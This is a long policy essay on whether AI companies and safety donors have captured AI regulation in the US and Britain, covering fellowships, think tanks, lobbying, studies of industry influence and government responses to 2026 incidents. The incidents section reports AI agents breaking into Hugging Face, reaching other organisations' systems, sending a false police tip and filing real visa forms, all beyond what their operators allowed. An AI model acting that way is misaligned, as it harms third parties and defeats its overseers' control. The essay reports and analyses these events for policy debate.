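Carpenter and Moss define capture as the work of the regulated industry. A donor who sincerely fears AI and funds researchers who share that fear may distort policy badly, but that is agenda-setting, not capture. The difference matters because a company usually wants a policy that protects its profits, while a donor with strong beliefs may want one that costs every company money.

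The two interests coincide most clearly on chips. Many safety donors and advisers want to keep advanced chips from China, and so does Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET for the White House, where Buchanan helped design the export controls. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. Buchanan says he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The controls may suit Anthropic now, but it is very unlikely that anyone wrote them for the company. Anthropic had no product on sale when officials issued the first broad controls in October 2022, and Republicans who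 distrust China supported them for their own reasons.

The interests diverged on licensing. Matheny and Alstott favoured it in 2023, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

Anthropic and safety campaigners diverged again in 2026 over a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill resembled the FRONTIER Act but was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden a lot of state law, and Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, criticised Anthropic's defence of the bill, and Amodei answered him at length. Safety campaigners would have had little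 reason to attack the bill if they were working for Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act's audits would spare most start-ups, and Meta, which Erickson considers the main target, could easily afford them. A rule against irreversible releases would hurt Meta more, because it publishes model weights, and could give Anthropic a real advantage. Sacks, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, also has interests of his own.

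### Advisers and groups funded by industry

AI companies have also paid for congressional staff. In December 2023 Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has run a fellowship programme for decades. The association chose the fellows, much as Horizon does. Although the arrangement attracted less attention than Horizon's, the conflict of interest was clearer, because the funders stood to gain or lose money directly from bills their fellows might work on.

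Build American AI, which is affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, tries to influence legislators through their voters. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law. Its director, Nathan Leamer, told Chalfant that industry has long helped to work out which policy questions matter in a new field. That is true, and it is also agenda-setting. The super PAC's donors have a commercial interest that is obvious without tracing money through a chain of charities. As a non-profit, Build American AI doesn't have to publish its own donors.

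Build American AI has not captured Congress either, by the standard applied to the Horizon fellows. It spent money to get a specific national law, but that law had not passed by early December 2026. Its spending is still better evidence of attempted capture than Moskovitz's, because its allies would profit directly from lighter rules.

### Think tanks in London

In 2023 Politico wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. Their influence came through jobs in government and advice from think tanks more than through donor-paid staff in Parliament. Von Knebel notes that the civil service also has formal schemes for borrowing private-sector experts. British think tanks don't have to name their donors, though many do.

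The largest is the Tony Blair Institute, which the former prime minister founded and which also advises foreign governments. In 2025 the New Statesman and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, reported that Larry Ellison's foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and promised another $218 million. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud computing to governments and AI companies. The institute says it remains intellectually independent.

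Its record with ministers is mixed. In June 2023 it proposed a national laboratory to research and test AI, and less than five months later Sunak announced the body that became AISI. By then his taskforce was doing similar work, so the proposal may have made little difference. In 2025 the institute supported the opt-out plan for copyright, which ministers later failed to get through. Oracle would gain from wider use of AI, but it does not make frontier models, so Ellison has more to gain from government contracts and demand for computing than from weak safety tests.

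The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a smaller think tank that works on extreme risks, is closer to the network Sacks describes. It has received money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In a June 2024 report, it called for a national system for reporting AI incidents, and in October 2026 the Cabinet Office proposed looking at one. The incidents of summer 2026 explain the timing much better than the two-year-old report, although officials may have found a ready plan useful.

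The Ada Lovelace Institute's main funder is the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that lives on an endowment from a car manufacturer. The institute focuses more than the safety groups do on harms people already experience, such as unfair decisions about benefits or jobs. Yet, like them, it has argued that AISI needs legal powers. Because it shares neither the safety donors' money nor their priorities, its agreement makes it difficult to dismiss compulsory testing as an idea that Anthropic's investors paid for.

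### Pay, hiring and the cost of doing without

Horizon's fellowship exists partly because the American government is bad at hiring technical people. Federal law caps most civil service salaries at a little under $200,000, and an AI company may pay several times that. But pay isn't the only problem. Many candidates had the technical knowledge but no policy experience, and hiring managers did not know how to judge them. Horizon's own standard salary in 2023 was only $105,000, and Zwetsloot said he kept it low enough to attract people who would later accept a government salary. He wanted government to have permanent experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not "overpower" it.

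The programme has since grown. In 2026 Horizon offered an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to put experienced people into executive offices quickly. It also offered mid-career professionals financial support while they moved into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon says more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That gives government some of the permanent expertise Zwetsloot wanted, and it means a donor's choice of fellows can matter for many years.

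Stretton's rule would solve the conflict, but a strict version would stop a Horizon fellow from working on AI at all, because Coefficient Giving has an interest in almost every part of AI policy. AI work is usually the reason an office wants a Horizon fellow. Senators would still need somebody to explain a model's test results, and without fellows they would depend more on the companies. Von Knebel warns that borrowed experts can increase a government's dependence if it doesn't build up its own knowledge in the meantime. Publishing the donors behind each fellow would help, and so would letting a congressional office choose the fellows while donors pay into a common fund.

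Congress could also pay for fellows itself. At Horizon's 2027 rates, a fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary, benefits and training allowance, so 100 fellows would cost about $15 million. That is slightly more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying between April and September 2026.

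## How both governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Donor-funded researchers had warned for years that AI agents might act outside their instructions. In the summer of 2026, agents from several companies did so on other people's computer systems, and both governments had to decide how to respond.

### The incidents

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers. METR later reported that about 700 agents had taken part.

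Other developers had similar failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that by the end of September Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had also disclosed a testing incident. In October Anthropic disclosed more unusual incidents. One model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Another was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form, but found the real form when the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the State Department processed.

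In June, an OpenAI agent also got access to data from Services Australia, the agency that pays welfare benefits, and to three other systems. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing the Guardian, says that OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until mid-September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor.

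OpenAI therefore waited at least two weeks after discovering the Australian breach before it told the government. Most of Anthropic's delay in reporting the Philadelphia tip came before the company knew about it. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened OpenAI's delay a lot and Anthropic's very little.

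According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the think tank GovAI, California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold in the state's existing reporting law. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of the summer's incidents only from researchers, government testers, the victims and the developers.

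### Counting the days

The fairest date to count from is probably 20 July, when a frontier developer first had good evidence that its agents had attacked another company.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since 20 July | New legal duty on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **29 September** | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 71 | None |
| **30 September** | FTC official confirms an investigation of AI companies | 72 | None, though the FTC can demand documents |
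| **4 October** | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 76 | None |
| **12 October** | British security package | 84 | None |
| **16 October** | Ten American incident practices | 88 | None |
| **5 November** | Justice Department announces its own task force | 108 | None |
| **30 November** | Burnham's statement to MPs | 133 | None |

Five of the seven responses came within 18 days of each other, about 11 to 14 weeks after the Hugging Face attack but less than five weeks after Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In early September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day, MPs questioned Burnham about AI at Prime Minister's Questions, as LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safe, and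 he announced no new rule. Politicians seem to have reacted at least as much to the publicity in September as to the attack in July, though new incidents were also still coming to light.

The FTC's investigation may not belong in the table. Reuters reported that an official had confirmed it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the attack can't have prompted it. The investigation is still the American step that depends least on the companies' goodwill, because the FTC can compel them to hand over records. It also puts Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, in an awkward position, since he is investigating several companies that signed the White House accord while helping to lead the task force meant to build on it.

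### What the accord commits companies to

Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the accord with Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the voluntary commitments of 2023, are not among the six. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

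- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord goes further than the 2023 promises, which focused on testing before release, by also calling for companies to monitor models during training.

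But nobody can enforce the accord. It rests on no statute and creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor, and since the auditor reports to the company's board, officials and the public may never see the findings. Even an FTC deception case would be hard to prove, because the promises are so general that almost any audit would satisfy them.

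Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little unfair, because the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the signatories did not say when, or what would persuade them that it was time.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, with Jay Clayton as chair and Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office as vice-chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders, according to Hindustan Times. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure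 as well as AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, but press accounts differ on when the period began. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report would be due on 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, it would be due on 1 February. Under the charter, the group is to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards, as well as the consequences of excessive regulation.

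Clayton made demands without waiting for the report. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Force said developers must report incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". On 17 October, according to MeriTalk, Clayton said Americans wanted to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and said he had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat.

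No federal statute backed these demands, but companies have good reasons to comply. The administration had restricted exports of two Anthropic models earlier in the year, and it can cancel contracts or withhold licences. Without a statute, though, companies can't know in advance what counts as late, and officials can be strict with a company they dislike and lenient with one they favour. A statute with a 72-hour deadline would set the same limit for every company.

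In ten practices issued on 16 October, NIST and two security agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the limits its operator set. The definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because an attacker tricked it, as The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. It doesn't require harm to anybody outside the company, so the visa applications would probably count. The agencies also cover near misses, and tell developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. The practices fit what happened in 2026 much better than California's threshold does, but they are voluntary.

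Hoefer identifies a problem that a compulsory scheme would share. The details that make a report most useful, exactly what failed and what the engineers knew beforehand, are also what a prosecutor or someone suing the company would want to read. At a meeting on 12 November, the Force discussed how to let operators of banks, power grids and other critical systems disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. Yet Clayton has said that if a company's AI hacks a website, "you are responsible". The two aims are compatible if the law protects the contents of a report but leaves the company liable for the harm. An existing law that protects some sharing of information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December.

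At the same meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting by AI developers. He had not finished them.

The Justice Department's task force has the strongest powers of the new American bodies, since it coordinates criminal and civil cases. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's purpose includes preventing the misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force also absorbs the work of the department's earlier AI task force, which was created on Trump's orders to challenge state AI laws. The same officials may therefore prosecute crimes involving AI and help sue states that try to regulate AI developers.

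### London's package and Burnham's change of mind

The British package of 12 October contained one firm decision, on cyber defence, and several plans to consider regulation. The government would extend its use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000. The Cabinet Office said the government would "explore" changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control, and look at how to report near misses. The government also promised more details later on support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a system. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the companies, "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he did not propose a penalty for those that did.

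A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November disrupted its systems and payments. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Nobody has published the numbers, so the increase could be from a very low base.

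That week the government published a letter to Burnham from AISI. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Companies were already using their models to build the next ones, and clear signs that people were no longer directing this process might appear only after it had started. AISI also said there was no reliable evidence that existing safety methods would control much more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which cited Politico.

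Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open about their risks. A cabinet committee can settle disagreements between ministers and agree on a bill, which removes one practical obstacle to legislation but doesn't guarantee it.

His larger plan is for the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts its summit. It would have four principles:

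- people keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

An international agreement could cover Chinese and American developers that a British regulator can't inspect. But G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and G20 members normally have to agree on the text, so Trump's government could refuse the parts about outside checks. The summit is not until 27 November 2027, almost a year after the announcement. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, as measured by AISI, keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold between the announcement and the summit. Burnham told MPs that waiting until the summit to respond would be too late, and AISI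 was to publish proposed standards before an earlier G20 meeting in Miami.

At home he again relied on the cyber bill. The bill did not clearly cover government services such as the one just attacked, and the government offered an amendment that would only commit ministers to reviewing whether it should (10 Downing Street). The Budget also provided another £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence.

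Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, thought it reflected poorly on Burnham that it took an attack on a government department and AISI's letter to get him properly interested. The criticism is mostly fair, because by late November he had been prime minister for four months and had known about the summer's incidents for most of that time. But he acted within about a week of the attack.

### What the companies asked for

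OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, which went further than anything Trump later put in the accord. A national law would also suit the company if it overrode state laws, as OpenAI had asked in 2025.

Three days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what badly controlled agents might do. He predicted that within six to 12 months more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he did not publish a calculation that outsiders could check.

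He proposed three steps (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*).

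In June, before the summer's incidents, Amodei wrote that the federal government should be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Hugging Face attack later made his argument much stronger.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the proposals into five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under these principles, the government could block a model that failed its tests. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and delayed the main training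 of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

### The cartel charge

Amodei wrote in the September essay that, for antitrust reasons, it would help if the American government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Townhall quoted Sacks as replying that Amodei should "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrict what they sell, usually to keep prices high.

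Sacks has a point about the law, since competitors that agree on how fast to improve their products risk breaking it, whatever their motive. By November the risk was real enough that *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) explained how to reduce it. Asking the government to supervise the talks makes a secret conspiracy less likely, but a government body can also keep out new competitors openly, as the federal board did in Stigler's airline example.

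Amodei has not settled the details that would determine whether his plan works as a cartel. If companies agreed to delay only models that fail a public safety test, with an outside body judging the results, they could still compete on price and on every model that passes. If the leading companies set the speed limit themselves and could apply it to a new rival, the agreement would be much closer to what Sacks fears. Sacks's objection also applies to the accord, under which competing companies will meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law, because only Congress could do that.

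In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) objects that industry doesn't need to capture these regulations because big business is their "father". This correction is useful because someone who looks for capture only in a rule's change of direction will miss a rule that favoured large companies from the beginning.

But the terms of a rule are better evidence of who gains from it than the identity of its proposer. A company can ask for a rule that costs it money because it fears an accident by a rival or believes in the rule. The proposed 60-to-90-day wait would fall hardest on the companies with the most powerful models and give the ones behind time to catch up, which is the opposite of an entry barrier. Audits and permanent evaluators are more suspicious because they have fixed costs, but they would keep rivals out only if the law also covered smaller developers.

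Anthropic's restraint is moderate evidence that Amodei means what he says. A six-week delay sets back a company in a close race, and evaluators with access to its training could embarrass it. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had an interest in looking responsible. It could also end both measures at any time, and outsiders can't tell how long the training would have taken without the delay.

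### Too little, or only voluntary

Other critics think the companies and Trump have offered far too little. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether the Super Intelligence Force would produce real protections or was a public-relations exercise. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded to Amodei's November essay by saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The article also cites safety experts who doubt that Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

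Casar is right that a company's promise is a poor substitute for a law, but Amodei was asking for a law too. They disagree about what it should forbid. Amodei says a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. That argument is weaker against incident reports and compulsory tests, which would slow American companies very little and which both men's supporters could accept.

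Corrosive capture is a poor explanation for the voluntary accord. Two of its six signatories had publicly asked for binding rules that same month, and Trump gave them less than they requested. His opposition to regulation is a simpler explanation. Those two companies may have said something different in private, though, and the other four may have wanted only a voluntary accord.

Both governments could announce a response within weeks once an incident had alarmed enough people. But by 4 December, 137 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, neither had placed a new legal duty on a frontier developer. Australia had committed to more after a breach it considered minor. Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and said he would create an AI safety regulator, though he agreed only to consider compulsory reporting.

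In Washington the next decision may come soon after the Force reports in February. Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders already want a bill on AI. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that mandatory incident reporting might even attract the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, although he calls the signs unclear. Congress might not need an override if Clayton's task force recommended a legal duty to report, since Trump would find it harder to veto a bill that his own task force had asked for.

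## Studies of industry influence across many cases

The history of one bill or export licence rarely shows whether a company persuaded a politician or merely agreed with him, as the argument over Trump and Nvidia's chips illustrates. Looking at many decisions together could help, because sincere belief becomes a less convincing explanation if officials repeatedly side with the companies, even when their party and voters want something else. Researchers have looked for such patterns by interviewing experts, coding news articles and analysing what companies write to government agencies.

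### What experts believed in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry's influence on American policy for general-purpose AI. They found people through lists of AI policy experts, web searches and personal referrals, and promised them anonymity. Two interviews were with congressional aides, one current and one former, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European and British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

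These people know about private meetings that leave no public record. But many also compete with company lobbyists for officials' attention, so they have reason to notice the companies' influence more readily than their own. Kevin Wei, who conducted the interviews, was himself a fellow at RAND, which had contributed to Biden's executive order.

Wei showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy. They named these six most often.

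| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
| **Advocacy** | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| **Academic capture** | 10 | Funding university research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
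| **Information management** | 9 | Withholding facts about models and training data while publicising favourable examples |
| **Status** | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and to famous chief executives |
| **Media capture** | 7 | Influencing the news coverage that in turn influences officials |

The numbers show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how much it changed policy. Agenda-setting may rank first partly because the category is so broad. Interviewees applied it to claims about China, companies' voluntary safety policies, and the habit of shifting arguments to technical details that the companies know best.

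Some of the answers are also out of date. Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the super PAC Leading the Future did not yet exist. Experts asked today would probably rate money as more important.

Most interviewees feared weak rules, including exemptions for particular companies and laws that put the duties on businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors. One of the three said developers were not trying to do this because they had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that is less convincing now, given what Anthropic is worth. Another argued that a regulatory barrier hardly matters when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point about the very largest models. The former congressional aide, by contrast, suggested that a big company might want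 its existing practices made law, because it would then pay little extra while its competitors had to catch up.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy. They named 14 different goals for regulation but agreed widely on only one, preventing harm, so even this fairly small group of specialists would have struggled to agree on the statement of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss require. The interviews are good evidence that well-informed people were worried about industry influence in early 2024, and of how they thought it worked. But the interviews can't show what the government would have done without that influence.

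### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count instances of capture. They sorted the ways companies gain influence into 27 "mechanisms", such as lobbying, the revolving door and retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

They chose 75 of the articles through a systematic search of Google News for coverage of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and Britain around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, they kept only the 683 Reuters articles with certain words in the title, including "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "summit". They then judged 181 of these relevant by title and sampled 75 of them. They drew the other 25 articles at random from 100 that researchers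 had shared in a private discussion forum.

Two people read each article separately and marked every mechanism they saw in it. Their initial lists were identical for only 21 of the 100 articles and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. They counted each mechanism in an article as a separate instance, which gave a final total of 249, with 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters ones.

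Two examples from Birhane and colleagues show how the coding worked. One article covered a company's "consent or pay" model, which typically makes people choose between letting a company use their personal data and paying a fee. The coders labelled this "misinterpret laws" because they thought the company had twisted the legal requirements to look compliant, without ignoring them completely. The other covered a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, reportedly formed to build closer ties with the German government. One coder labelled this as economic coercion of a government and the other did not. They decided that coercion required an explicit threat, and removed the label.

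The coders were evidently careful, but another team could have judged either example differently. Neither involved a company getting a law changed.

The most common group of mechanisms, found in 55 articles, concerned public debate and knowledge, and includes hyping a technology, playing down its risks and complaining of unfair treatment. Outside that group, the coders most often found companies disregarding existing laws (17 percent of articles) or misinterpreting them (14 percent). Many of these were disputes about privacy, copyright, competition or labour law. A company that breaks copyright law may do a lot of harm, but it hasn't captured the regulator unless it also gets the law changed or left unenforced. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, a large part of the 249 would therefore not be capture. Another of the 27 mechanisms, "government adopting industry framing", could apply to a minister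 who reached the same view as the companies independently.

The choice of articles also made a large difference. The coders found lobbying in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24 percent and 5 percent respectively. Every forum article contained at least one mechanism because the researchers had built that collection from articles about capture. The Reuters figures better reflect ordinary news, but they probably understate lobbying because most private meetings are never reported.

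Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether these mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. Yet they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. The count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. An article about the Senate's 99-to-1 vote to protect state AI laws would probably have added an instance of lobbying to the count, even though the companies that wanted to override those laws lost. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist for someone investigating a particular decision.

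Neither study has a comparison group, such as similar policies that the companies left alone, and neither was designed to sample the industry's defeats. Both looked for capture, so their evidence can't show how often companies try to influence policy and fail.

### What companies write to federal agencies

Written comments on government proposals avoid some of these problems, because they record what each side asked for before anyone knew the result. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They were testing the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

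They found little support for it. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not reliably more likely than other commenters to cite their own work, though when they cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet been peer reviewed.

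This is useful evidence against a simple version of the theory, but other versions could still be true. A frontier company's real advantage is its knowledge of its own models, which it can assert in a comment without citing anything. The business category also covers more than frontier developers. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so companies may be leaving the detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them.

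Tran and colleagues did not check whether agencies did what the commenters asked. The studies they summarise from other fields have mixed results. Susan Yackee and her co-authors found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies cited a comment, they changed nothing in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, partly, Love thinks, to protect the rule in court. Counting how often an agency mentions a company would therefore overestimate the company's success.

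Officials may also ignore nearly everyone who comments on a policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The American one, about models whose weights anyone can download, received 326 comments, 74 percent from individuals and 9 percent from companies. The study found that officials in all three countries did not appear responsive to the comments. It did not test industry influence. But if comments have little effect, companies' small share of them is a poor measure of their power, because they may have better ways to reach officials.

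Governments could make industry influence easier to study. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains how its working group revised a draft after more than 60 submissions from academics, companies and non-profit groups. But it summarises the feedback without saying who made which point, because the group had promised contributors privacy, so outsiders can't tell whose requests changed the text.

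### The 2025 AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the best opportunity so far to compare what commenters asked for with what they got. The White House had asked for comments that February and published 10,068 of them in April.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the comments closely and used an AI model to classify the whole set by type of organisation and outlook. They discarded 485 as off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from what they call civil society. That last category includes private individuals, trade associations and large companies outside technology, so it puts business lobbies together with civil rights groups.

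The close reading is more informative. The companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation, but they disagreed about a good deal else:

- Andreessen Horowitz wanted to protect developers from rules "based on speculative fear".
- IBM preferred voluntary impact assessments to compulsory outside audits.
- Anthropic said developers should have to test their models if there was evidence of serious national security risks.
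- Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted limits on the spread of powerful ones.

The industry therefore had no single list of demands for the White House to accept or refuse. Carvão and colleagues published their paper in June, before the plan came out, so they could not compare the industry's demands with the plan.

Political reactions to the plan are a poor substitute for that comparison. Public Citizen's *People’s AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight* reports that a coalition of more than 90 groups declared that Big Tech interests had written the plan, but they said so before the White House had published it. Companies were pleased. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) called the plan the industry's "dream", though one business association criticised an accompanying order against "woke" AI. But a strong critic of the plan, quoted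 in Public Knowledge's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, thought that some of the experts' comments had reached the White House too, and pointed to the plan's support for evaluating AI systems.

*AI in every home*, by the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, takes a better approach by comparing comments from about 755 organisations with the actions recommended in the final plan. But even an exact match between a comment and an action would not show that the comment led to the action. In January 2025, before he asked for comments, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. A company that requested lighter regulation in March was therefore asking for something he had already decided to do. The best evidence of influence would come from requests that went against the administration's known position, or from issues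 on which companies and other commenters wanted opposite things.

### A sample that includes the defeats

A more conclusive study would cover every proposal made in a given place and period, whatever happened to it. For each clause, researchers would record what companies and other groups asked for and whether they got it. In the RAISE Act, for example, the lower fines would count as a success for the bill's opponents and the restored 72-hour deadline as a failure.

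Studies of influence need to include the bills that companies ignored, because most bills fail anyway. Only 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills that CCIA counted in 2025 became law. A company that opposed all 1,134 would seem to have won 88 percent of the time, even if its opposition had no effect. Suppose instead that companies opposed 200 bills and 180 of them failed, a rate of 90 percent. If 88 percent of the bills they ignored also failed, their opposition would seem to have made very little difference.

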